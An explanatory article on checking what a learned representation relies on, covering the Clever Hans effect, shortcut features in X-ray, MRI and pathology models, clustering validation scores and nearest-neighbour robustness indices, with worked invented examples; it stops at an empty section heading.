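# Checking what a learned representation is based on, with explanations and inspection by hand

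## What is being checked, and what to write down first

In most machine-learning systems, a trained model first turns the input, such as an image, a sound recording or a stretch of DNA, into a list of numbers, and later steps use that list in place of the input. The list is the input's *representation*, or embedding. One model, trained once on a very large collection, can serve many purposes. A hospital might use the model's representations to search for similar scans, or to train a smaller model, called a *downstream model*, for one diagnosis on a few hundred cases.

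Checking a representation means finding out which properties of the inputs its numbers depend on. A representation can give good results while depending on an irrelevant one, such as text printed in the corner of a scan. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that every downstream model may then inherit the fault.

### From an input to a cluster

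A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. For an X-ray, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel. The representation is the output of a late layer, often several hundred numbers. We write z = f(x), where x is the input, f is the trained model and z is the representation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task, such as matching images to their captions. Nobody decides what the individual numbers should stand for, so anything that helps with the training task can end up in them.

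Two inputs count as similar when their representations are close. A common measure is the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two representations. A *cluster* is a group of inputs that an algorithm puts together because their representations are close. The algorithm k-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns every input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The goal is the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between inputs and centres, but k-means sometimes stops at a grouping that is good but not the best.

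K-means does not use labels. A *label* is a category, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy", that a person gives an input or that comes from a record. People often use labels afterwards to judge the clusters. But a cluster that holds nearly all the pneumonia cases does not by itself show that the representation has captured pneumonia.

### Two features, four cases

An invented collection contains 200 chest X-rays, 100 labelled "pneumonia" and 100 labelled "healthy". The X-rays vary in two features. One is lung opacity, a whitish patch where an air-filled lung should look dark. This is the *wanted feature*, the property that people intend the representation to be based on. The other is a text mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. This is an *unwanted feature*, one that helps on the data at hand but should not matter. The mark helps here because that hospital happened to send most of the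 pneumonia cases.

Of the 100 pneumonia X-rays, 95 show an opacity and 95 have the mark. Of the 100 healthy ones, 5 show an opacity and 5 have the mark. No pneumonia X-ray lacks both features and no healthy one has both, so 20 X-rays have one feature without the other.

Now shrink the representation to two numbers, z = (a·o, b·t). Here o is 1 if there is an opacity and 0 if not, t does the same for the text mark, and a and b are the strengths with which the model registers each. The squared distance between two X-rays is

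a²(o − o′)² + b²(t − t′)².

In an "opacity model" with a = 3 and b = 1, a difference in opacity adds 9 to the distance and a difference in text adds 1. The best grouping into two clusters therefore splits the collection by opacity. In a "text model" with a = 1 and b = 3, the best grouping splits it by text. Each model's clusters match the labels on 190 of 200 X-rays, or 95%.

No measure of agreement can separate the two models, since both produce one cluster of 95 pneumonia and 5 healthy cases and one cluster of the reverse. Silhouette, a score that ignores labels and uses only distances, is also identical because the two models are mirror images of each other. They differ on X-rays from a hospital that prints the mark on every image, where the text model puts every patient in the pneumonia cluster. Within the original collection, the two models disagree only on the 20 X-rays that have the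 opacity or the text but not both.

Clusters can also disagree with the labels, which makes four cases:

| | Clusters rest on lung opacity | Clusters rest on the text mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Clusters agree with labels** | The representation works, and for the intended reason | The representation works until the mark changes |
| **Clusters disagree with labels** | The representation may be sound and the labels at fault | The representation fails, and a score exposes the failure but not its cause |

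The top right cell is the *Clever Hans effect*, a correct output reached through an unwanted feature. In the early 1900s a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse read 98% of numbers correctly when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present did. He found that the horse was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head.

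*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to machine-learning models, including one that recognised pictures of horses by a photographer's watermark. The text model also has real counterparts. For example, Kauffmann and colleagues found a medical image model that treated COVID-19 X-rays as similar because they shared printed text.

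### A case from Alzheimer's research

Real cases are often less clear-cut than the horse. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people, using 1,980 MRI scans from ADNI, a widely used research collection. Half the scans came from patients and half from controls of similar age and sex. Unlike k-means, this network learned from labels, but a high score can be doubted for the same reason.

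They suspected skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain. To test this, they trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, they kept the shades of grey in one version and converted the other three to black and white at different brightness thresholds, which removes most of the contrast between grey and white matter.

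Accuracy was 71% with the skull left in and 82% with it removed. Black-and-white versions of the stripped scans, which discard texture, still reached between 78% and 82%. The team also made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a network's output back through its layers to score each part of the input. The scores were concentrated at the edge of the brain tissue. So the cue was the brain's outline, which skull-stripping turns into a sharp border.

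Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline carries information about the disease. The journal version, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (December 2025), describes volume measurements as well established. It is also hard to blame the software alone, because scans with the skull left in, reduced to black and white at the highest threshold, still gave 78%. Tinauer and colleagues make a good case that grey-white texture contributed little, but the paper seems inconsistent about whether the outline is a wanted feature. The introduction lists structural atrophy among the markers a model ought to use, while the discussion treats reliance on volume, which atrophy changes, as the shortcut. Whether the outline is wanted should be settled before training anything.

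### Three ways a label misleads

Suppose a representation does rest on the wanted feature. Its clusters can still score badly, because the labels may be wrong.

Alzheimer's is a good example because doctors find it hard to diagnose in living patients. Tinauer and colleagues cite figures showing that doctors correctly diagnose 71–87% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear 44–71% of people without it (specificity). In a group of 100 people with the disease and 100 without, a representation that separated them perfectly would match the doctors' labels for only 115 to 158 people, or 58% to 79%. It would look mediocre to someone who took the labels as truth. The even split is an assumption, and the cited figures describe diagnosis in general, not the ADNI labels.

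Labels can also be too coarse. In the ADNI selection, "Alzheimer's disease" covered patients with clinical dementia ratings from 0.5 (very mild) to 2.0 (moderate). Thirteen of the 201 healthy controls also had a rating of 0.5. Clusters that followed severity would split the patient group in two and put some controls with the mildest patients. A comparison with the two labels would count both results as errors, though a neurologist might find those clusters more useful than the labels.

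The third problem can arise even when every label is correct. A label may be correlated with a *nuisance variable*, a recorded fact about how an input was produced, such as the hospital or the scanner, that should not shape the representation. In the invented X-rays, the label "pneumonia" is correlated with the hospital whose X-rays have the printed mark. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, describes two real examples. In one, a classifier detected Alzheimer's in a set of recorded interviews with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent stretches, presumably from differences in the recording conditions. In the other, covering the lungs in chest X-rays made no difference to how well certain models detected COVID-19.

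The nuisance can come from a human choice as well as from a machine. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. They attributed this to how radiologists had chosen which two-dimensional slices of each scan to include.

Wrong labels and coarse labels both make a sound representation look bad, while labels that track a nuisance variable make a poor one look good. All three effects can influence a single agreement score, and they may partly cancel.

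### The list to write before looking

The people doing the check start by writing down which features should matter, which should not, what metadata exist, and what finding would count as failure. They do this before anyone looks at the results.

Writing this down first matters because people can easily interpret ambiguous results in their own favour. Wilhelm von Osten, the owner of the horse Hans, provides an early example. In one series of 108 tests, Hans wore blinders that were too small to block his view reliably. Pfungst judged that Hans could not see the questioner in 25 tests and could in 44, and left the other 39 undecided. Hans was right in 24% of the unseen tests and 72% of the undecided ones. Von Osten counted the undecided tests as unseen, which raises the unseen score to about 53% and makes Hans appear to manage without any visual cue. Agreeing beforehand on how to count undecided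 tests would have prevented that interpretation.

For the X-ray collection, the list might run:

- **Should matter:** opacity inside the lungs, including its size and position.
- **Should not matter:** printed text, anything outside the body, overall brightness.
- **Metadata:** hospital, scanner model, date, the patient's age and sex, whether the patient stood or lay down, and every processing step since the X-ray was taken.
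- **Failure:** more than three of the ten X-rays with a text mark and no opacity land in the mostly-pneumonia cluster.

The text model would put all ten there and the opacity model none. The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a stricter team might set it at one, but it should be fixed before anyone sees the clusters. The criterion also requires someone to record opacity and text separately from the diagnosis, at least for a sample. If nobody has done so, it is better to find out early.

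Processing steps belong in the metadata because of cases like the Alzheimer's scans. Tinauer and colleagues chose scans with the same field strength and slice thickness, matched patients and controls by age and sex, and tabulated the sites and scanner makers. No one could have suspected the brain's outline from those records, because the sharp border came from software run on every scan after it left the scanner.

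Some features will not fit either of the first two lines. The brain's outline, for example, is partly a sign of disease and partly a product of the software. It is more honest to list such a feature as undecided, with a note on what would settle it, than to force it into either line.

The list records human expectations, which can be wrong. The interpretability company Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model that computes representations of DNA fragments from blood. A downstream model uses these representations to detect Alzheimer's. Earlier research had tied the disease to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and the researchers expected methylation to be the dominant signal. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that fragment length was dominant instead. A checker with a strict list might have dismissed fragment length as an artefact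 of how laboratories handle blood.

The researchers instead built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUROC was 0.78 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.55 for a classifier built from methylation. With so few people, the 95% intervals are very wide, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the result is no more than encouraging. Goodfire also acknowledges that its explanations identify what drives a prediction, but don't show whether it is disease biology or an artefact of data collection.

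*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes models that succeed by using features that hold up on new data but for which no human yet has a concept. On Boge's account, Clever Hans features do not hold up on all the relevant data. This suggests recording that a surprising feature was not on the list, then testing it on data from somewhere else. The new data need to come from a place with different practices, because a text mark would pass the same test at any hospital that also prints it mainly on its pneumonia cases.

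## What purity, silhouette and the Rand index measure, and what they leave open

After writing the list, most people begin by clustering the representations and computing a score, since that takes minutes and gives a single number. Hassan, Tayfor and colleagues (2024) counted about forty popular scores in *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices*. Most are either external or internal. An *external score* measures how well the clusters agree with labels. An *internal score* measures how tight and well separated the clusters are, and needs no labels.

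### Purity and the Rand index need labels

To compute *purity*, find the most common label in each cluster, count the items that have it, add up the counts and divide by the total number of items:

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

Here N is the number of items and nₖⱼ is the number of items in cluster k with label j. A textbook page, Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, works through an example with 17 documents in three clusters. The most common label in each cluster accounts for 5, 4 and 3 documents respectively, so purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17, or about 0.71.

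Whether a purity of 0.71 is good depends on the sizes of the classes, the groups that the labels define. The largest class in the example has 8 documents, so putting all 17 in a single cluster would already give a purity of 8/17, or 0.47. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2026) proves that purity never falls below the largest class's share of the data. If 95% of the patients in a screening collection are healthy, every clustering of them has a purity of at least 0.95.

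Splitting a cluster can raise purity but never lowers it. Suppose a cluster holds six diseased and four healthy patients, which adds 6 to the sum. If the cluster is split, each piece adds at least the number of diseased patients in it, so the pieces together add at least 6. When every item has its own cluster, purity is 1, even if the representation consists of random numbers. A purity score is therefore close to meaningless without the number of clusters.

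The *Rand index* works on pairs of items. A pair counts as an agreement if the two items share both a cluster and a label, or if they share neither:

RI = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

The 17 documents form 136 pairs. Of these, 20 are together in both groupings and 72 are apart in both, so the Rand index is 92/136, or 0.68.

Random groupings can do well on this measure. Take 100 items with ten labels of ten items each, and deal them at random into ten clusters of ten. Most pairs are apart in both groupings simply because there are many groups, and the Rand index averages 0.83. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for this:

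ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

E is the average Rand index over random groupings with the same cluster and label sizes. An ARI of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance average, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the 17 documents, E is 0.57, so a Rand index of 0.68 becomes an ARI of 0.24.

Another family of external scores uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty written H = −Σ p log p, where the p's are the shares of the groups. Entropy is 0 when every item has the same label, and it grows as the labels become more numerous and more even. *Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about an item's label once its cluster is known:

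I = H(label) − H(label | cluster)

Splitting clusters never lowers mutual information, a weakness it shares with purity. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) divides mutual information by the average of H(label) and H(cluster), which penalises a large number of clusters. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) also subtracts the average expected by chance, as the ARI does. The same clustering of the 17 documents scores 0.71 on purity, 0.68 on the Rand index, 0.36 on NMI and 0.24 on the ARI, so a purity from one paper is not comparable with an ARI from another.

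### Silhouette needs only distances

Silhouette starts from two averages for each item. One, a, is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster. The other, b, is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An X-ray with an average distance of 2 to its own cluster and 8 to the nearest other cluster has s = (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. With the distances reversed, s is −0.75, which suggests the X-ray is in the wrong cluster. A value near 0 means the two clusters overlap at that point. The score for a whole clustering is usually the average of s over all items.

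*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), a study of clustering in networks, finds that silhouette suits compact, well-separated groups and scores irregular ones too low. In a crescent-shaped group, the two tips are far apart, so *a* is large even though the group is continuous. The study also finds a bias towards large clusters. The score averages over items, not clusters, so a small cluster contributes little to it, which matters if that cluster contains the cases of a rare disease. When groups are weakly separated, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette tends to give too few.

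### Eight X-rays and two encoders

Eight invented X-rays are enough to work out all of these scores by hand. Four come from diseased patients, and each shows a lung opacity and a printed text mark. The other four come from healthy patients and show neither. Two *encoders*, the trained models that compute the representations, each turn an X-ray into a single number. The opacity encoder outputs 10 if there is an opacity and 0 if not, and the mark encoder does the same for the text mark.

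The opacity encoder and the encoder that ignores the lungs both output 10 for the diseased patients and 0 for the healthy ones, so k-means with two clusters gives the same result for both, and both get perfect scores. Distances are 0 within a cluster and 10 between clusters, so every X-ray has a silhouette of s = (10 − 0)/10 = 1. Purity is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. Of the 28 pairs of X-rays, 12 are together in both the clusters and the diagnoses, and 16 are apart in both, so the Rand index and the ARI are both 1.

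Now a new batch arrives with two X-rays of each combination: opacity and mark, opacity only, mark only, and neither. As before, the patients with an opacity are the diseased ones. The mark encoder's clusters look like this:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cluster at 10** | 2 | 2 |
| **Cluster at 0** | 2 | 2 |

Its outputs are still exactly 10 or 0, so silhouette stays at 1. Purity falls to (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5, the lowest value possible when half the patients are diseased. Four pairs of patients are together in both groupings and eight are apart in both, so the Rand index is 12/28, or 0.43. The chance average E is 0.51, which gives an ARI of −1/6.

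The ARI is negative, even though the clusters seem unrelated to the disease, because an even split of diseased and healthy patients produces fewer agreeing pairs than average. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight X-rays for one cluster. In 36 of them, each cluster gets two diseased and two healthy patients, and the other 34 all produce more agreeing pairs. The even split therefore has the lowest ARI possible for groups of these sizes, −1/6.

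The opacity encoder still gets 1 on every score in the new batch. The external scores now differ between the two encoders, but only because someone assembled a batch in which disease and mark vary independently.

Even then, a low score doesn't show whether the encoder or the labels are at fault. Suppose a clerk filled in the diagnosis column from the name of the hospital, so that "diseased" really means "has the mark". The opacity encoder puts the four X-rays with an opacity in one cluster, and two of those have the mark. Its table again has a 2 in every cell, with the same silhouette of 1, purity of 0.5, Rand index of 0.43 and ARI of −1/6. The mark encoder scores 1 on every measure, so anyone choosing by these scores would wrongly keep it over the opacity encoder.

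The scores could not distinguish the opacity model from the text model earlier because none of their formulas includes the X-ray itself. Purity, the Rand index and mutual information depend only on the table of counts. Silhouette depends only on the distances between representations and on which item is in which cluster.

A better formula of the same type would not show which property of the input produced a grouping. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) compares 26 internal scores on 16,177 datasets with eight clustering algorithms. Such a comparison can show which score best picks out a good grouping from a set of candidates, but not what produced the grouping, because none of the 26 scores takes the input's features into account separately from the numbers being clustered.

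### Comparing encoders by silhouette

Silhouette can also score a less accurate encoder higher when the clusterings come from different encoders. Suppose an encoder is given X-rays of four diseased and four healthy patients. It outputs 10 for three of the diseased patients and 0 for everyone else, so it gets one diseased patient wrong. Its clusters have no spread, so its silhouette is a perfect 1. Another encoder outputs 10 for two of the diseased patients and 12 for the other two, and 0 for two of the healthy patients and 2 for the other two. Its clusters match the diagnoses exactly, but their spread lowers its silhouette to about 0.87.

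Wang and Ye (2024) prove a general version of this in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*. They show that even when an internal score ranks groupings correctly within each encoder's representation, comparing scores between two encoders can give the wrong order, however much data there is. The proof assumes a mild condition on how much the two representations differ. Roughly, the difference between the two sets of distances can outweigh the difference between the two groupings.

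Measuring distances on the raw pixels would give all encoders a common basis for comparison. But when the number of dimensions is very large, the nearest and farthest points are, under fairly general conditions, almost equally far away. Then a and b are nearly equal, and silhouette is close to 0 whether the grouping is good or bad.

Wang and Ye propose scoring every grouping in every encoder's representation. Their method then keeps a set of representations that rank the groupings similarly and score them highly, and takes a weighted average. They tested it on simulated data with 1,000 points in 20 groups and 50,000 features, as few as 50 of them informative. In most settings, the method's rankings agreed with the true groups better than the alternatives did. This is a sensible way to reduce noise but offers little protection against a text mark. If most of the encoders have picked up the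 mark, their rankings will agree for that reason. Wang and Ye acknowledge that poor representations can also agree.

### Silhouette in single-cell biology

Single-cell research provides a real, large-scale example. Biologists measure which genes are active in individual cells. The measurements from one donor or laboratory form a *batch*, and batches differ partly for technical reasons. Integration methods compute a representation that should mix the batches while keeping different cell types apart.

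Many researchers use silhouette to judge how well batches mix. Within each cell type, they treat the batches as clusters, compute each cell's silhouette s, and average 1 − |s|. If the batches mix well, a cell is about as close to another batch as to its own, so s is near 0 and the score is near 1. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouette this way.

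They identified a flaw they call the nearest-cluster issue. Suppose there are four batches of one cell type, two from each of two laboratories. The average distance between cells is 1 within a laboratory and 10 between laboratories. For any cell, a is 1, and b is also 1 because the nearest other batch comes from the same laboratory. So s = 0 and the mixing score is a perfect 1, although the two laboratories' cells haven't mixed at all.

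Rautenstrauch and Ohler fix this by computing b from all the other batches instead of only the nearest one. In the example, b becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, s becomes 6/7 and the mixing score drops to 0.14. They also replace ordinary distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two representations and ignores their lengths.

The flaw appeared in real data when Rautenstrauch and Ohler compared representations with no, weak and effective integration. On an atlas of 51,367 breast cells, the batch silhouette ranked them in reverse order. On bone marrow cells from four donors at two sites, it also gave higher scores to representations with stronger batch effects. It ranked the representations correctly on a lung atlas of 584,944 cells, though the scores barely differed.

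Silhouette did somewhat better when used to measure whether cell types stay apart. It produced the expected order on the breast atlas, but on the bone marrow data it gave almost the same score to no integration and weak integration. So silhouette can be right, but a researcher with a new dataset can't tell from the score whether it is right for that dataset.

ARI and NMI, computed between clusters and cell-type labels, ranked the representations as expected in every dataset. This is good evidence for external scores when the labels are reliable. However, Rautenstrauch and Ohler followed the usual practice of choosing how fine the clustering is to get the best ARI and NMI, so the results show these scores under favourable conditions. Both scores also measure only how well the representation preserves cell types, and Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend a separate score for batch mixing.

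### Classes are not clusters

The external scores succeeded there because cell types were the groups the biologists wanted to find. Elsewhere, researchers often treat labels from a dataset made for another purpose as the correct clusters. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019) object to this practice in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, arguing that a class is a property of each individual item, whereas a cluster depends on where items lie relative to one another. A class can form several clusters or share one with other classes.

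Their case studies include these results:

| Data | Clusters found by k-means | Silhouette | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, 2 classes | 2 | 0.608 | 1.000 |
| Artificial points, 2 classes | 3 | 0.746 | 0.499 |
| Heights and weights, men and women | 2 | 0.531 | 0.569 |
| Wrist sensor, going up or down stairs | 2 | 0.702 | −0.070 |

The artificial points form three clearly separate clumps, two of which belong to the same class. Finding all three, rather than merging the two that share a class, raises the silhouette score and halves the adjusted Rand index (ARI). A researcher who selects the clustering with the higher ARI would therefore merge two separate clumps.

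The height and weight data show the opposite. The points for men and women overlap so much that Zhang and colleagues see one cloud, and treating it as one cluster gives an ARI of 0. In the sensor data, the recordings of people going downstairs form two groups, one of which overlaps with the recordings of people going upstairs. The class labels, used as clusters, have a silhouette of −0.035.

Their last case, which concerns 310 orthopaedic patients, is weaker. For one of its two pictures, they deliberately chose the two axes that showed a class breaking up.

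The studies show that classes and clusters can differ, but not that the clusters are the better answer. Clusters with a silhouette of 0.702 don't help someone who needs to tell going up from going down. They might even be a nuisance effect of how people wore the sensor. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues more carefully that a test against known classes is informative to the extent that the classes are good models of the clusters the researcher wants to find in new data. It adds that researchers usually don't investigate whether the classes are good models.

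One dataset can also have several correct groupings. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) introduces Clevr-4, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with four separate sets of labels: texture, shape, colour and number of objects. Each set has ten categories, and knowing an image's category in one set gives almost no information about its category in the others. A representation that sorted these images perfectly by shape would therefore get an adjusted score of about 0 against the colour labels. This is the same result as in the eight-X-ray example, although here both the grouping by shape and the colour labels are correct.

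Some benchmarks now allow for more than one correct grouping. *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) tests internal scores on 62 datasets that experts have grouped, some in more than one way. An internal score passes if it is high for the experts' groupings and lower for others. This is fairer than accepting only one grouping, but it still depends on the experts having thought of the grouping that matters.

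### When silhouette does track the labels

There is also evidence in silhouette's favour. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) clustered image encoders' representations of 26 datasets with several methods and compared silhouette with AMI. The encoders had been trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some had learned from the category labels and others from the images alone (self-supervised learning).

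A clustering's silhouette score was strongly correlated with its agreement with the labels. The correlation was stronger when the team first reduced the representations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Lowe and colleagues conclude that silhouette can be a good substitute when there are no labels, but they note that Xu and colleagues had found silhouette inconsistent in 2022.

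This is a much broader test than the single-cell study, and it makes a blanket rejection of silhouette hard to defend. If an encoder pulls photographs into tight groups, those groups often correspond to the categories people care about. But a correlation across many datasets does not mean that high silhouettes will go with high AMI on any one of them. The exception in this study was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, labelled by the digit in the centre. Silhouettes on SVHN were about as high as on other datasets, but the AMI was very low. The team inspected the clusters and found that they corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits than to the digits themselves.

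Lowe and colleagues also scored clusters against several sets of labels for the same images. One dataset contains artworks, toys and other renditions of objects, labelled both by object and by art form. With one architecture, clusters from the encoder trained on category labels had an AMI of 34% with the object labels and 19% with the art-form labels. Clusters from the encoder trained by the self-supervised method DINO had 18% and 24%. The encoders group the same images by different properties, so neither is better in general, but a benchmark that used only one set of labels would rank one of them as worse.

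On a dataset of microscope images of breast tumours, the same DINO encoder's clusters had an AMI of 14% with malignancy and 35% with the microscope's magnification. Part of this gap comes from the AMI formula. With 32 equal clusters, a label with two equal classes can reach only about 33%, and a label with four only about 57%. Even allowing for these limits, the clusters followed magnification more closely than malignancy. Comparing clusters with recorded conditions such as magnification is therefore one way to check what a representation is based on.

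Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that every encoder they tested had trained on ImageNet-1k and that all the data were images. The relationship did not hold for untrained networks, so silhouette may be a poor guide early in training. They also suggest using silhouette to estimate how well a model will do on a new, unlabelled dataset, but they describe this use as unvalidated and advise checking it against AMI on a small labelled sample. That check seems essential for a medical dataset, where differences between scanners or hospitals could easily produce the tightest groups.

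### What each score is good for

| Score | Needs labels? | Good for | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silhouette** | No | Choosing the number of clusters within one representation | Clusters are irregular or uneven in size, or come from different encoders |
| **Purity** | Yes | Seeing how mixed the clusters are | There are many clusters, or one label dominates |
| **Rand index** | Yes | Counting agreements pair by pair | There are many groups, so chance agreement is high |
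| **Adjusted Rand index** | Yes | Comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters | The labels are wrong, too coarse or about something else |
| **Adjusted mutual information** | Yes | The same comparison when label sizes are very uneven | The labels are wrong, too coarse or about something else |

Two clusterings can get similar adjusted scores even when one has purer clusters and the other splits each class across fewer clusters. Tiffeau-Mayer clustered 2,000 images of handwritten digits with k-means and varied the number of clusters. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) stayed close to 0.5 from about 8 clusters to 100. Over that range the clusters became much less mixed, but each digit was scattered over more of them, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

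Tiffeau-Mayer therefore recommends reporting two numbers:

homogeneity = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)

parsimony = 1 − H(cluster | label) / (log N − H(label))

Homogeneity is 1 when no cluster mixes labels, and parsimony is 1 when no label is spread over several clusters. A hospital searching for similar scans might accept a hundred small, unmixed clusters, but a researcher looking for a handful of disease types would not. Parsimony treats every division within a class as a fault. Tiffeau-Mayer points out that this is unsuitable when the aim is to discover disease subtypes, which is often why people cluster medical data.

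For checking a representation, the table of counts behind an external score is more useful than the score itself. The table shows which clusters mix which labels, and so which X-rays to look at next. The failure criterion suggested earlier for the X-ray collection is a similar count, but it groups the X-rays by opacity and mark instead of by diagnosis.

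## Testing the representation against recorded nuisance variables

If someone has recorded the hospital or scanner behind each input, you can test the representation more directly than by scoring clusters. For a given input, you find the inputs with the closest representations and count how many share its wanted class and how many share its value of the nuisance variable. This test also takes the least work, since it needs no training or clustering.

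Pathology is the best-studied case. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it with dyes that make the cells visible, and scans it into a very large image called a slide. Software divides the slide into small square tiles. *Foundation models*, large networks that usually learn from many slides without diagnostic labels, turn each tile into a representation. Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, so tiles from one medical centre tend to look alike even when the tissue differs.

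### Counting nearest neighbours

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the representation of every input.
2. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours, leaving out images from the same slide or patient.
3. Note whether each neighbour has the same class and whether it has the same value of the nuisance variable.
4. Add up the counts over all inputs and compare them.

In the eight invented X-rays, opacity and text mark vary independently. With the mark encoder, each X-ray has exactly three neighbours at distance 0. All three share its mark, but only one shares its diagnosis. Over all eight X-rays, that makes 8 neighbours with the same diagnosis and 24 with the same mark, a ratio of 8/24, or 0.33. The opacity encoder reverses these counts, so its ratio is 3.

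The test fails on the earlier batch, where opacity and mark always coincided. There, all three neighbours share both the mark and the diagnosis, so the ratio is 1 for either encoder. The data must therefore include cases where the class and the nuisance variable do not coincide.

### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this count into a score called the Robustness Index:

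Rₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all samples and j over the k nearest neighbours of sample i. The biological class is y, the medical centre is c, and 1(·) equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts neighbours that share the sample's class, and the denominator counts those from the same centre. De Jong and colleagues set k to 50 and used cosine distance.

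The data were 2,000 tiles from TCGA, a large public collection of cancer slides. The tiles covered five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres. Twenty combinations of cancer type and centre were available, and each supplied 10 slides, with 10 tiles per slide.

Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow had 0.93, UNI had 0.88 and Phikon had 0.84. Phikon-v2 had 0.74, lower than Phikon, although one would expect the newer version to do better.

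The value 1 is a sensible dividing line here because, in the data the team chose, two tiles drawn at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. In a collection with many classes and few centres, the dividing line would be much lower.

De Jong and colleagues also traced how centre information affected predictions. They classified each tile by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours responsible for each wrong prediction. For this they used only breast and colon cancer tiles, which came from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

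### PathoROB changes the formula

The original index counts neighbours that share both the class and the centre on both sides of the fraction. They show nothing about which of the two matters more, and they pull the ratio towards 1. PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen and colleagues published in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), kept the name "Robustness Index" but dropped these neighbours. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the new definition:

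RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO (same class, other centre) and OS (other class, same centre) are counts of neighbours. The index runs from 0 (centre dominates) to 1 (biology dominates), so Virchow2's 1.2 from January 2025 is not comparable with any PathoROB figure. The mark encoder would get 0/(0 + 16) = 0 and the opacity encoder 16/(16 + 0) = 1. On the batch where opacity and mark always coincide, the formula gives 0/0, which is better than the original's 1 because nobody can mistake it for a result.

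PathoROB has three datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models and found indices from 0.463 to 0.877. Even together, adjusting the stain colours and statistically correcting the representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

The new formula also has a weakness, because it can in effect score models on different tiles. PathoROB finds the k that best predicts the class for each model, then uses the median of these values for all models. On Camelyon, its dataset of lymph-node tiles with and without breast cancer, Grisi and colleagues arrived at k = 11. With so few neighbours, most tiles had only neighbours that shared both their class and their centre, and the index leaves such tiles out. Between 10% and 46% of the 20,400 tiles contributed, depending on the model.

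Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from every tile until they have found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours. With d for the average distance to each group, a tile's margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If the OS neighbours average a distance of 0.6 and the SO neighbours 0.2, the margin is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A negative margin means that the OS neighbours, which are from the same centre but the wrong class, are closer than the SO neighbours. The ranking of models barely changed, but the margins also show how many tiles are affected. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the best median, 13% of the Camelyon tiles had a margin of zero or below. For Hibou-L, the worst model, the figure was 99%.

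### Silhouette with hospitals as the clusters

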